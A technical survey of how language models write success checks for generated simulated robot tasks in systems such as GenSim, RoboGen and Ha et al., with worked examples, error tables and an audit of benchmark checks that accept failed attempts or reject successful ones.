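# Success checks written by language models for generated robot tasks

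## GenSim: success as target poses and zones

Some robot-learning pipelines have a language model invent simulated tasks and write some or all of each task's success check. A success check is code that reads the simulator state, meaning the exact positions, joint angles and contacts that the simulator holds, and returns whether the robot has done the task. GenSim is a pipeline of this kind, in which a language model invents tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm and writes the code that sets them up. In *GenSim*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023) started from 10 human-written tasks and used GPT-4 to reach more than 100. The model has only a small part in the success check. It lists objects and the places where they should end up, and older code, written by people, compares positions with a threshold.

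That older code comes from CLIPort, a set of language-conditioned tasks that extends an earlier benchmark called Ravens. The robot is a UR5e arm with a suction gripper. Each action is a pair of gripper poses, such as where to pick and where to place.

### From an idea to task code

The pipeline runs in two modes. In goal-directed mode, a user names a task, and the model either implements it or proposes simpler tasks that would help a robot learn it. In exploratory mode, the model is given no target and proposes a task unlike the existing ones.

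Both modes use the same chain of prompts. The first prompt lists the available object models, some good example tasks, some bad ones with the reasons they are bad, and the names of past tasks. The model replies with a task name, a one-sentence description and the objects it needs. Wang and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 1 for this step, to get variety, and to 0 for the code. A longer variant of the chain adds a summary of the base class and of common mistakes. The model then picks reference tasks from a task library (four in the printed example). It receives their source code in the final prompt and writes a Python class.

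The library starts with the 10 human-written tasks and grows as the pipeline accepts generated ones. Later tasks borrow from both, so they can copy a wrong target that gets into the library.

### The goal entry

A generated class places the objects and then specifies success as an ordered list of goal entries, each with eight fields. The base class that the team released on Hugging Face defines the fields and the tests on them, though it may differ in detail from the version used for the paper's printed examples. The last column below gives the values for one generated task, *color-ordered-insertion*.

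| Field | Meaning | Value in *color-ordered-insertion* |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The objects to move, each with a rotational symmetry | One L-shaped block, no symmetry given |
| Matches | A grid of ones and zeros: which object may go to which target | A single 1 |
| Target poses | Positions and orientations to reach | The pose of the fixture of the same color |
| Replace | Whether several objects may use one target | No |
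| Rotations | Whether the gripper may turn while placing | Yes |
| Metric | "Pose" or "zone" | Pose |
| Parameters | The zones and their sizes, for the zone metric | None |
| Maximum reward | This entry's share of the total reward of 1 | 1/4 |

Under the pose metric, an object at horizontal position (x, y) matches a target at (x\*, y\*) if

√((x − x\*)² + (y − y\*)²) < 1 cm.

The code does not compare heights. If the entry gives the object a symmetry angle s greater than zero, the code also requires the difference in rotation about the vertical axis, modulo s, to be under 15°. A square block has s = 90° because it looks the same after a quarter turn. If the model leaves the symmetry out, the code sets it to zero and skips the angle test. An entry with n objects and maximum reward R gives a reward of R/n for each object that matches one of its allowed targets.

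The zone metric estimates how much of the object's volume is in the zone. The code fills the object's bounding box with a grid of points 2 cm apart, calculates the fraction that lie within the zone's rectangle and below a ceiling of 30 cm, and gives a reward of R times that fraction.

Once the reward for an entry comes within 0.01 of R, the code deletes that entry and moves to the next. The episode counts as a success when the list is empty or the total reward exceeds 0.99.

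The tolerance depends on how the instruction is worded. The base class searches the instruction for certain words and loosens the tolerance from 1 cm to 5 cm if it finds "bowl", or to 2 cm if it finds "rope". If the instruction called the same bowl a "dish", the tolerance would stay at 1 cm.

### One task worked through

The task described in *color-ordered-insertion* is to insert differently colored L-shaped blocks into the fixtures of matching color "in a specific order". The code places four fixtures and four blocks, one of each in red, blue, green and yellow, at random free spots. It then adds one entry for each block in turn, with the pose of the same-colored fixture as the target. Each step's instruction follows the template "put the {color} L shape block in the L shape hole".

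Suppose the robot starts with the red block. After the placement, the code measures the horizontal distance between the block and the red fixture. If the distance is under 1 cm, the code adds 0.25 to the reward, removes the red entry, and changes the instruction to the blue block. After four such placements, the total reward is 1.

The model chose the objects, their sizes, the pairing of blocks with fixtures, the reward shares, the wording and a limit of 20 steps. The framework supplied the distance formula, the tolerances, the reward accounting and the end condition. Because the model writes no comparison, it cannot get the units of a threshold wrong, reverse an inequality or compare the wrong coordinates. When it mishandles an entry, the code often crashes. The frequent errors that Wang and colleagues listed include match grids of the wrong size and attempts to read a third component from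 a pose that has two.

The division does not ensure that the entries match the instruction, and in this example they match only loosely. The model gave no symmetry, so under the released base class a block lying crosswise on top of its fixture counts as inserted if its center is within a centimeter of the target. The check also does not enforce the order, because the code tests only the first remaining entry at each step and keeps no record of when a block arrived. A robot that places blue before red gets no credit for blue at first, but once red is in, the blue entry clears on the next step. Both are false acceptances, since the check passes although the robot has not done the task as described. The check can also cause a false rejection. The instruction does not specify which of the four holes to use, so a red block in the green fixture satisfies the instruction but fails the check.

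### What a completed demonstration can expose

A scripted program called the oracle produces the demonstrations GenSim uses to train robot policies, the learned programs that control the robot. It reads the first goal entry and skips any object that already matches a target. From the rest, it chooses the object farthest from its nearest allowed target, uses a perfect segmented image to pick a point on it, and computes the gripper pose that would put the object exactly at the target pose. The project's notes on the goal list, hosted on Hugging Face, describe this arrangement as an agent with a pick-and-place primitive following the defined goal.

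A completed demonstration is evidence that the simulation works: the objects exist and the camera sees them, the gripper can lift them, the target is within reach, and the object stays where the oracle puts it. It also shows that the entries can be satisfied. For example, an entry that lists two separate zones can never give full reward in the released code, because the code counts every point once per zone and a point can lie in only one of them. The oracle would fail on such a task, which would reveal the fault.

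If the model writes the wrong target pose in an entry, the oracle moves the object there and the check passes, because both use the pose in that entry. Neither program uses the instruction, apart from the search for words like "bowl". Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that model-written checks often come from the same model that wrote the program under test. In GenSim, the oracle and the check also share the same data.

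In the printed code for *four-corner-pyramid-challenge*, the target poses do not match the instruction, which is to build a pyramid in each of four zones "with the sequence red, blue, green, and yellow from bottom to top". The code computes six positions for a pyramid in each zone (three at the bottom, two above them, one at the top) and assigns them in list order, one per color. Red, blue and green end up side by side on the bottom row, yellow sits above the gap between red and blue, and the other two positions stay empty. An oracle that followed these targets would earn the full reward without building a pyramid or ordering the colors from bottom to top.

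The same task exposes a weakness in the human-written code. The field that sets whether objects may share a target affects the oracle, but the released reward code never uses it. Since the pose test ignores height, a stack of four red blocks at one target would pass the red entry, which was meant to require one red block in each zone. This kind of error affects every task that uses the framework in the same way, but it is arguably easier to deal with than a wrong target because one change to the base class would fix it everywhere.

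Smaller models produced starker mismatches. Wang and colleagues print several models' attempts at a task called *cylinder-in-colorful-container*. In the attempt from a fine-tuned GPT-3, the instruction is to put the cylinder into the red container, but the code builds three containers, explicitly excludes red from their colors, and accepts any of the three as the goal. The GPT-3.5 attempt shuffles the cylinder and container colors separately and then pairs them by list position, so all four pairs match the instruction in only one of 24 runs on average. Either program may have crashed for other reasons before anyone could run a demonstration, but a completed demonstration would not have shown that the targets were wrong.

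### The admission tests and how many tasks passed

Wang and colleagues put each generated task through a series of tests, and a task that fails one counts as failing all the later ones. The first checks whether the code is valid Python in the expected format. The second runs the code, which catches references to nonexistent object files and indexing errors. The third requires the oracle to reach every subgoal and collect the full reward. The reward requirement matters because the base class also reports an episode as done whenever the goal list is empty, and the oracle empties the list itself when no object to pick is visible.

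This third test also appears in later work. Zook (2025) includes a unit test for a food-packing task in the same framework. It likewise requires the oracle to finish within the step limit with a total reward within 0.01 of 1.

After the demonstrations, GenSim uses a language model again, this time as a critic. It gives the critic the task's description and code along with the current library, and asks whether the task is interesting enough to add and whether the code achieves what the description says. It asks three times in parallel, at temperature 0.5, and accepts the task only if the answers agree. This is the first automatic step that compares the goal entries with the description, and it sometimes catches errors. One proposed task was to rearrange L-shaped blocks in a given color order from left to right. In one reply, the critic rejected the task as a near-duplicate. In another, it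 pointed out that the code added goals in the order of the color list, regardless of where the fixtures were on the table. The paper does not report how often the critic catches or misses such errors.

The exploratory pipeline produced 120 tasks that could generate demonstrations. Separate prompts for description and code, with reference tasks supplied, worked better than a single prompt for both or a prompt with few references. Wang and colleagues also held out 10 tasks and gave each model three attempts at each. GPT-4 did best. Fine-tuning on the GPT-4 tasks brought GPT-3.5 and the open model Code Llama closer to its performance. With prompting alone, Code Llama either copied the example code or gave random answers. In the slides for their conference talk on *GenSim*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2024) show that pass rates on the second test, running without error, ranged from 0.33 to 0.90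 across the setups they compared. Differences of a few percentage points mean little because each model had only 30 attempts.

These rates describe the models of 2023, and a current model would very probably make far fewer syntax and runtime errors. This does not mean that wrong targets have become proportionally rarer, because the rates never measured them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics do not capture mismatches between a task's instructions and its behavior. They give the example of a task with instructions such as "place the red cylinder on the red stand" and code that instead stacks as many cylinders as possible on a single block. They call the metric imperfect and conclude that generated tasks can need some manual filtering before anyone trains a policy on them.

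Policies that Wang and colleagues trained on single generated tasks scored 75.8% on average, against 76.6% for the human-written CLIPort tasks. This suggests that the generated tasks are learnable, but it does not show that their targets are correct. The score is based on each task's own goal entries, so a policy that has learned to reach a wrong target scores just as well.

The remaining check is human review. Three people with different amounts of experience watched videos of 30 generated tasks. Mostly without reading the code, they judged whether the robot's actions matched the instruction and whether the task was worth having. They took 5 to 17 seconds per task on average.

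| Reviewer | Seconds per task | Share passed |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 12.83 | 0.80 |
| User 2 | 5.11 | 0.63 |
| User 3 | 17.4 | 0.41 |

The caption to these figures gives success rates above 50%, which is true of the average but not of the third reviewer. The rejected share is not an error rate for the checks, because a reviewer could also reject a task for being dull, and the spread suggests that the three reviewers applied quite different standards. A video of the oracle also shows only the one outcome that the entries aim at. A viewer could see that a pyramid had its colors in the wrong places, but not that the check would also have accepted a tower. A later comparison scores GenSim's success conditions directly, and its figures belong with the other measured error rates.

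### What GenSim2 changed

*GenSim2* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) moved the approach to a different simulator, SAPIEN, and to objects with hinges and slides, such as boxes, drawers, laptops and safes. These objects require more than pick-and-place or an oracle that carries an object to a listed pose, so the pipeline generates the solver, the program that attempts the task, separately from the task itself. After a language model writes the task code, the pipeline runs it, renders an image of the scene, and passes the image and a few labeled keypoints on the object to a multimodal model, GPT-4V. GPT-4V writes constraints for a motion planner called kPAM, which works out how the gripper should meet the object, and then the motions that follow. Where the planner fails, reinforcement learning can be used instead, with a reward function, code that scores each step to guide the learning, which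 a language model writes from the task code.

This is a real but partial improvement to the success check. A completed demonstration in GenSim2 means that two separately generated pieces of code agree. If the task code requires a closed lid and the planner opens it, the task fails and someone can notice. But the two are not independent, because the solver starts from the generated task and can repeat any misreading in it. Hua and colleagues also left only one movable joint in each articulated object, which probably helps because it gives the model fewer ways to name the wrong part.

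The paper reports two rates, measured on at least 10 generations per setting. The execution rate is the share of runs that finish without a software error, and the solution rate is the share in which the solver solves the generated task. The paper compares these rates with those of RoboGen, a system in which the robot learns from generated reward functions.

| System and kind of task | Execution rate | Solution rate |
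|---|---|---|
| GenSim2, single motion | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| RoboGen, single motion | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| GenSim2, multi-step, assembled from existing tasks | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| GenSim2, multi-step, split up by GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| GenSim2, multi-step, split up by OpenAI o1 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| RoboGen, multi-step | 0.76 | 0.43 |

The solution rate is defined for the task as generated, so a solver that satisfies a wrong success check still raises the rate. GenSim's third test has the same limitation.

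People also remained involved. Hua and colleagues tried GPT-4V as an automatic judge of planner configurations and found that it could give irrelevant responses about three-dimensional scenes. In their user study, three people each created five tasks with GenSim2 and five by hand. GenSim2 cut the average time per task by 60 to 70 percent, to between 159 and 292 seconds, and most of that remaining time was spent waiting for the language model. Hua and colleagues list hallucination, both in inventing meaningful tasks and in coding them, among the method's limitations.

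## RoboGen and later systems: success as free code

In GenSim, people wrote the code that compares positions, and the language model only supplied the targets. In RoboGen, the model writes the whole check in ordinary Python, including which quantities to read from the simulator, what values they should reach and how close is close enough. Such a check can cover tasks that a list of target poses cannot, such as closing a lid or turning a knob, but it can also contain mistakes that GenSim's design ruled out, such as a wrong threshold.

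### From an object to a list of sub-steps

*RoboGen* (Wang, Xian et al., 2024) starts with a robot and an object, such as an oven or a trash can, that the program samples from a fixed pool. GPT-4 receives the object's articulation tree, which lists its rigid parts (links) and the joints between them, along with a label for each link. It replies with several tasks, each with a name, a short description, any further objects needed, and the links and joints involved. Alternatively, the program can prompt GPT-4 with a few sample tasks.

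The pipeline uses further prompts to build the scene. GPT-4 lists the objects with their sizes and locations, and the pipeline retrieves matching 3D models from Objaverse, a database of more than 800,000 objects. GPT-4 also sets the starting angle of each relevant joint, on a scale from 0 (the lower limit) to 1 (the upper limit). The prompt includes an instruction to assume that the lower limit is the object's natural state, so for a door, 0 means closed. The prompt for the success checks repeats this assumption, which is false for some objects.

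GPT-4 then splits the task into sub-steps and picks a method for each. The robot approaches, grasps and releases objects using ready-made motions backed by a motion planner. For sub-steps with continuous contact, such as turning a knob, it uses reinforcement learning (RL), learning by trial and error from a reward function. For soft materials such as dough, the pipeline instead optimizes the robot's path using a fixed measure of distance between the current and target shapes. Tasks with rigid and articulated objects average 3.13 sub-steps, about half of which use RL.

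A single long prompt produces the sub-steps, the choice of method, the reward functions and the success checks. It lists 13 simulator calls that the code may use, which return, for example, an object's center of mass, a joint's angle and limits, a link's bounding box, or the name of the object the gripper is holding. Three worked examples come before the new task: fetching an item from a refrigerator, setting an oven's temperature, and putting a toy car in a box. In the prompt for legged robots, the sample reward functions return a number but no success value.

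### One check per sub-step

The appendix includes GPT-4's full answer for a task called "Throw Trash Away", in which the arm puts a piece of trash in a trash can.

| Sub-step | Method | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Grasp the lid | Ready-made motion | The gripper holds the lid |
| 2. Open the lid | RL | The lid's joint is within 10% of its range from the upper limit |
| 3. Grasp the trash | Ready-made motion | The gripper holds the trash |
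| 4. Put the trash into the can | RL | The trash's center of mass is inside the bounding box of the can's body, after the code shrinks the box by 5% at each side |
| 5. Release the trash | Ready-made motion | The gripper holds nothing |
| 6. Grasp the lid again | Ready-made motion | The gripper holds the lid |
| 7. Close the lid | RL | The lid's joint is within 10% of its range from the lower limit |

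In the RL sub-steps, one function returns both the reward and the success value. To open the lid, the code reads the joint angle q and its limits and computes d = |q − q_high|. The reward is −5d minus the distance from the gripper to the lid. The sub-step succeeds if

d < 0.1 × (q_high − q_low).

No check covers the task as a whole. The code tests the position of the trash only in sub-step 4, while the gripper is still holding it, and the later sub-steps test only the gripper and the lid.

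The bounding box also only roughly matches the can's shape. If the can is round, about a tenth of the shrunken box's footprint lies outside the can, in the corners. Trash held in one of those corners would pass sub-step 4 and then fall to the floor when the gripper let go. The robot could still pass sub-steps 5, 6 and 7, and the whole task would then be wrongly counted as a success.

The same condition can reject trash that is already in the can. The scene file sets the longest dimension of the can to 60 cm and that of the pile of paper to 5 cm. If the can is 60 cm tall, shrinking the box raises its bottom by 3 cm. The center of a pile lying in the can would be at most about 2.5 cm above the can's floor, so the check would fail unless the floor is thick. Adding this condition at the end of the task would therefore not be enough to fix the sequence.

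The 5% margin comes from the toy-car example in the prompt, where the box was 25 cm across and the car 10 cm long. The margin there was at most 1.25 cm and probably did no harm.

### Faults in the worked examples

The worked examples also contain faults. In the refrigerator example, the robot should put a can of soda on the table. The check requires the can's center of mass to be within 6 cm of one arbitrary point on the table's surface, so a robot that puts the can anywhere else on the table fails. An upright can fails even at that point, because the scene file makes the can 20 cm tall, which puts its center 10 cm above the surface.

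The oven example shows a different difficulty. The instruction is to set "a desired temperature", without giving a value. The code sets the target at one third of the knob's range and accepts any position within 10% of the range from that target. Many of the generated tasks are just as unspecific, such as turning a laptop screen "to a certain angle". A yes-or-no check needs a number, so the model has to make one up, and the check then rejects a robot that made a different but equally valid choice.

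The simulator calls also don't cover some outcomes. One generated task is to turn on a faucet so that water flows, but none of the 13 calls returns anything about water, so the check can only test the position of the switch.

The code in the toy-car example tests whether the car is inside link_4 of the box, but the box has no such link. GPT-4 chose the correct link for the body of the trash can instead of copying this error. It also added a step to release the trash, whereas the toy-car example ends with the car still in the gripper. GPT-4 evidently adapts the examples to the new object, but it may keep a constant such as the 5% margin without testing whether it suits the new sizes.

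### What follows a wrong pass

For a task with several sub-steps, Wang, Xian and colleagues run the learning algorithm eight times on each sub-step and start the next one from the end state with the highest reward. Choosing that state by reward rather than by the success value, as they describe, gives some protection against a loose success check. In sub-step 4, for example, the reward also rises as the trash gets closer to the center of the can, so a run that ends there gets a higher reward than one that ends in a corner of the bounding box.

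This protection fails if all eight runs go wrong, because the system still selects the one with the highest reward. If no run opens the lid, for example, the robot picks up the trash with the can still closed, and sub-step 7 later passes immediately because the lid is already shut. A check that wrongly passes has much the same effect, since no later check repeats an earlier one.

RoboGen's published success rates, which average 0.774 over 69 tasks, come from a person who watched videos of the learned behavior, not from these checks. A loose check therefore could not inflate the rates directly, but they also don't measure the checks' accuracy. RoboGen lists large-scale verification of learned skills as an open problem and suggests feedback from multimodal models.

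The team also inspected 155 generated tasks by hand and found 19 failures. It attributed 13 to the scene, 6 to the reward function, and none specifically to a success check. The inspection covered the decompositions and rewards, so 6 in 155 is not an error rate for the checks. But rewards and checks are closely related, because the code usually derives both from the same quantity. In the task "Fold Chair", the reward encouraged the robot to unfold the chair. If the code computed the success value by following the pattern in the prompt, it would also have counted an unfolded chair as a success.

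Four of the 19 failures involve the meaning of a joint angle. The rewards for folding and unfolding a chair were both reversed. In two other tasks, a window the robot should open halfway was already open at angle 0, and a pair of eyeglasses was already unfolded. The prompt's assumption about the lower limit is unsafe in these cases. The team suggests using a vision-language model to work out which state each angle represents.

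Two more of the reward failures were for knocking on a door and for moving the robot's hands back and forth, as if washing them. The team found it hard to get correct rewards for motions like these. A success check that reads only the current state also has trouble detecting a knock, because the door looks the same before and after. The code would need to keep a record of contacts over time, and none of the listed simulator calls returns one.

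"Open Window Halfway" and "Unfold Chair" are on the failure list but also appear in the table of success rates, at 1.0 and 0.5. The team intended those rates for tasks with correct training supervision, so it may have repaired both tasks first. If so, the success rates describe a set of tasks with somewhat fewer errors than the pipeline produced on its own.

### Gen2Sim and Eureka

*Gen2Sim* (Katara, Xian and Fragkiadaki, 2023) uses nearly the same form of check. Its prompt contains one example reward function, for opening a microwave door. The function rewards the robot for moving the gripper closer to the handle and for opening the door further, and it returns success when the door's joint is within a small tolerance of its upper limit. Again, the same code computes both the reward and the success value, and both depend on the door's joint.

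Katara and colleagues handle the hand-over between sub-tasks slightly differently. They train a policy for one sub-task until it converges, then start the next from states close to where the previous policy ended. Convergence only means the policy has stopped improving under the generated reward. If that reward is wrong, the policy can converge on the wrong behavior, and the next sub-task begins from there. Katara and colleagues report that the policies solve the tasks after convergence, and show this with videos rather than an error rate for the checks.

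In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues also have a language model write reward functions, but they test many candidates by training a policy with each one. They score the policies with a measure of task success that people wrote, and the model uses the results to revise its rewards. A reward that encourages unfolding a chair would get a low score if the human-written measure required a folded one.

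RoboGen mentions this kind of feedback as a way to improve its rewards. But Eureka's method needs a trustworthy measure of success, and a newly invented task has no human-written one. If RoboGen used its own generated checks for the scoring, the search could favor rewards that lead the robot to satisfy a wrong check.

### A separate function that triggers retries

*Scaling Up and Distilling Down* (Ha, Florence and Song, 2023) uses no reward function. People supply the instructions and scenes for 18 tasks, and GPT-3 writes the plan and the success checks. It first makes ambiguous instructions more specific, for example by turning "send the amazon package for return" into opening the mailbox, placing the package inside, raising the flag and closing the lid. It then divides the task into a tree of sub-tasks, and ready-made programs carry out the grasps and motions.

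For every task in the tree, including the complete one, GPT-3 finishes a Python function that returns true or false. The function receives the simulator state from before and after the attempt. Instead of raw positions and angles, it mostly uses a small set of predicates, which are ready-made yes-or-no tests that people wrote:

- Contact is true if two objects, or any of their parts, touch.
- Activated and deactivated are true if a joint is near its maximum or minimum value.
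- On top of is true if two objects touch and the direction of contact is within about 8° of vertical.
- Inside is true if at least 75% of the object's bounding box lies within the container's bounding box.

For opening the mailbox, GPT-3's function contains a single line, which tests whether the mailbox lid is activated.

In this system, if the check returns false, the robot repeats the same sequence without first resetting the scene. Each retry uses a new random seed, which gives the robot different grasps and placements. The robot moves on only when the check returns true or the time runs out. Ha and colleagues then train a policy on the trajectories that passed, with at least 500 per task.

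The two kinds of error therefore have different effects. After a false acceptance, the robot moves on too early, and the failed attempt can enter the training data as a success. Repeated attempts also give a loose check more chances to pass by accident. After a false rejection, the robot keeps working on something it has already finished and may undo it. If time runs out, the filter discards the trajectory, so the main harm is lost data.

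The team measured the results with human-written success functions. By this measure, retries raised the average success rate of data collection from 8.8% to 33.8%. The policy trained on the filtered data reached 67.0%, compared with 32.2% for a policy trained on data without retries. This is good indirect evidence that the generated checks were accurate enough to be useful. It does not show how many wrong trajectories the checks let through, because the team did not train a comparison policy on data filtered by the human-written functions.

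The team also assessed the generated conditions directly, with 10 samples per task. GPT-3 got 91.1% right, compared with 48.3% for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 10.0% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Even with predicates to build from, GPT-3 got about one in eleven conditions wrong. The team ran GPT-3 at temperature 0, where repeated answers to the same prompt are nearly identical, so the samples may not be very independent. These models are several generations old, and a current one would probably do better. For the four sub-tasks of the mailbox task, the team reports 100% accuracy for both the plan and the checks. The failures there came from the robot's motions, which succeeded between 28.5% and 94.2% of the time.

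A function can also be stricter than the instruction. One example in the prompt is to move a sock into a washing machine that starts out closed. The instruction does not mention closing the door, but the sample function requires the sock to be inside and the door to be closed again, on the principle that a robot should put things back as it found them. In the team's drawer tasks, such as moving a pencil case into the top drawer, the final evaluation's stated condition is only that the object is inside the correct drawer. A generated function that followed the washing-machine example would also require the drawer to be closed, so it would reject some attempts that the evaluation accepts.

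### Whole environments, and checks built from predicates

In some later systems, the model writes the success check together with almost everything else. Video2Policy builds simulated tasks from videos, and a single query produces the scene, the reset code, the success check and the reward. In OMNI-EPIC, a language model writes each environment as a program, including a function that tests for success by reading the simulator state rather than using a model to judge images.

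Writing the scene, the reward and the check together makes it easier to keep names and units consistent, since the check refers to objects that the same code has just created. It also makes shared errors more likely. If the model misreads which container an object should go into, it can build all three parts around that misreading, and they will still agree with each other.

RoboLab, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, instead assembles success checks from a library of ready-made predicates, so the model selects and combines tests rather than writing the geometry for each one. This partly restores GenSim's division of labor, but the predicates cover a wider range of conditions than GenSim's target poses and zones.

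### The same drawer task in three forms

Take the instruction "put the pencil case in the top drawer and close the drawer". The three pieces of code below are illustrations and do not come from any of these systems. In the style of RoboGen, each sub-step would have its own reward and success value:

```python
# Illustrative code: two of the sub-steps
def put_case_in_drawer(sim):
    case = sim.position("pencil case")
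    low, high = sim.bounding_box("top drawer")
    success = all(low < case) and all(case < high)
    reward = 5 * success - distance(case, (low + high) / 2)
    return reward, success

def close_drawer(sim):
    opening = sim.joint("top drawer")
    closed, fully_open = sim.joint_limits("top drawer")
    gap = abs(opening - closed)
    return -gap, gap < 0.1 * (fully_open - closed)
```

This form is convenient for learning because each sub-step defines what the robot should do next. But the code never tests the two conditions at the same moment. If the pencil case falls out while the robot is closing the drawer, both sub-steps still pass. The 10% tolerance may also be too loose, since a drawer that can slide out 40 cm would count as closed with a gap of almost 4 cm.

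A separate Boolean function can test the final state as a whole:

```python
# Illustrative code: one free-form check
def case_is_stored(start, end):
    case = end.position("pencil case")
    low, high = end.bounding_box("top drawer")
    inside = all(low < case) and all(case < high)
    shut = end.joint("top drawer") < 0.02
    released = end.held_object() is None
    return inside and shut and released
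```

This function would catch the fallen pencil case. It could also compare the start and end states, for example to check that the other drawers have not moved. But the model has to get every detail right. The 0.02 means 2 cm for a sliding drawer but would mean 0.02 radians, or about 1°, for a hinged door. If the drawer's joint value decreases as the drawer opens, the test for "shut" passes however far open the drawer is. Neither mistake would cause an error when the code runs.

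With a predicate library, the check is much shorter:

```python
# Illustrative code: a check built from predicates
success = all_of(
    inside("pencil case", "top drawer"),
    closed("top drawer"),
    not_held("pencil case"),
)
```

The model no longer chooses a threshold or calculates with coordinates, and a person can compare these three lines with the instruction in a few seconds. The model can still name the bottom drawer by mistake or leave out a condition. It is also limited to what the library can express. With only the activation predicates from Ha and colleagues, for instance, it could not express "open the window halfway", because they test only for the two ends of a joint's range. RoboGen's free code can set any angle as the target.

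Predicates also have their own thresholds. Ha and colleagues note that their vitamin bottle and toy horse are too tall to fit in the drawer upright. If the bottle stands in an open drawer with more than a quarter of its bounding box above the rim, the "inside" predicate returns false, although most people would say it is in the drawer. Correcting the predicate once would fix this for every task, as with GenSim's base class.

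A library also doesn't determine what a joint angle means for a given object. RoboGen's eyeglasses are unfolded when the joint is at 0, so a predicate that equates "open" with the joint's maximum would return success when they are folded, unless someone had recorded the correct direction for that object.

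## How a check comes to disagree with its instruction

People who write success checks by hand get them wrong too. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the checks of three simulated robot benchmarks for disagreements with the task instructions and found at least one in 49 of 142 tasks. They describe the checks as hand-written, so their study shows what kinds of error occur and gives a human baseline, but it does not measure how often a language model's checks are wrong.

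Such baselines are rare. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robot policies. A verifier is any program, model or person that scores a robot's behavior. Song and colleagues cite the survey for the observation that researchers report a verifier's error rate far less often than the success rates it produces.

The audit covered RoboTwin 2.0, which has 50 tasks for two-armed robots; RoboDojo, which has 42 simulated tasks (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026); and kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365, which must number 50 to make up the total. Language models helped make two of these benchmarks. For *RoboTwin 2.0*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a multimodal model write templates for the instructions. For *RoboCasa365*, Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026) asked language models to outline the multi-step tasks and then wrote the task code themselves.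 A disagreement in RoboTwin 2.0 can therefore begin in either the hand-written check or the model-written instruction.

Song and colleagues call a false acceptance a "phantom success" and a false rejection a "silent failure". They judge both at the moment of the verdict. A benchmark episode ends when the check first returns success, so what the robot would have done next does not count.

### Five causes

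A check has a *missing condition* when it tests less than the instruction requires. In RoboTwin 2.0's bottle-shaking task, the check passes once the robot has lifted the bottle 3 cm off the table, even if the robot never shakes it. The final state doesn't show whether the bottle was shaken, just as it doesn't show whether the robot knocked on the door in RoboGen's task.

An *unstated requirement* is a condition that the check enforces but the instruction doesn't mention. In one RoboTwin 2.0 episode, a robot places a stapler on a mat, as instructed, and lets go. The check still returns failure because the stapler's yaw (its rotation about the vertical axis) is 5° away from an angle that the instruction never mentions. In RoboDojo, a check rejects a digit 8 that the robot has placed upside down, although an 8 looks the same after a half turn. GenSim has a symmetry field to prevent this kind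 of error.

A *proxy signal* is a quantity that stands in for the one that matters. RoboTwin's checks test whether a gripper is open by reading the last command the robot sent to it. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also reports this. The command must be above 0.8 to count as a release and below 0.2 to count as a grasp. In one test, the gripper held a computer mouse 21 cm above the stand where it belonged. The check returned success one physics step after the command to open, before the fingers had moved. The opposite error is also possible. If a cup is standing on its coaster and the arm has left, but the last command was 0.7, the check returns failure for as long as the command stays at 0.7.

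*Loose geometry* means the region or tolerance is too large. In RoboCasa365, a straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside the cup, and fruit beside an overturned colander counts as in the colander. Many of the benchmark's checks call shared helper functions that test only contact and horizontal distance, so every task that uses a helper has the same weakness.

In a *transient success*, the check's conditions hold only briefly. For example, each block in a stack of three can overhang the one below by an acceptable amount while the whole stack is unstable. The check passes at the first step, and the benchmark records a success. Within 60 milliseconds the stack is falling, and the check would return failure.

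Song and colleagues assigned each of the 61 defects they found to one main cause.

| Cause | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 10 | 7 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Unstated requirement | 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Proxy signal | 15 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Loose geometry | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Transient success | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
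| All defects | 31 | 18 | 12 | 40 | 21 |
| Tasks with a defect | 25 | 13 | 11 | | |

Only the proxy signal causes checks both to accept failed attempts and to reject successful ones. Each of the other causes produces one kind of error, almost by definition. For example, a check that tests too little will accept some failed attempts. The list has no separate entry for geometry that is too tight, such as RoboGen's shrunken bounding box, but this would presumably count as an unstated requirement.

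Faulty checks can make robots look either better or worse than they are, and the mix of errors differs sharply between benchmarks. RoboCasa365 has 17 false acceptances and one false rejection, RoboTwin 2.0 has 20 and 11, and RoboDojo has three and nine.

### Searching beyond the demonstrations

These faults survived in benchmarks that already test their checks to some extent. RoboTwin 2.0 runs a scripted demonstration on each seed, a number that fixes the starting scene, and uses the seed for evaluation only if the demonstration passes the check. Like GenSim's oracle test, this shows only that the check accepts one way of doing the task. The filter may also hide some false rejections, because the benchmark drops any seed on which the check wrongly rejects the demonstration.

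SimAudit, the pipeline that Song and colleagues built, looks for the states that demonstrations miss. It has four stages.

1. **Read.** A language-model agent receives the instruction, the task code with the check and its helper functions, the evaluation loop, and the scripted demonstration if there is one. From the instruction alone, it writes down what must be true for the task to be done. It then writes down, from the code alone, what the check accepts.
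2. **Guess.** The agent proposes up to four states in which the two descriptions disagree. For each, it predicts the verdict of the check and the opposite judgment of a person, and names the line of code responsible.
3. **Stage.** The agent writes a short program that creates the state in the unmodified simulator, using the robot's own motions where possible. The original check then runs on that state. If the program fails or creates the wrong state, the agent revises it.
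4. **Review.** The pipeline runs the program again with cameras. A separate vision-language model sees the instruction, the pictures and the verdicts, but never the code, and judges whether the claimed disagreement is visible.

Writing the two descriptions separately is meant to stop the code from influencing the reading of the instruction. The separation is imperfect because one agent receives both. It is stricter for the reviewer, whose judgment matters more because the reviewer can remove a candidate.

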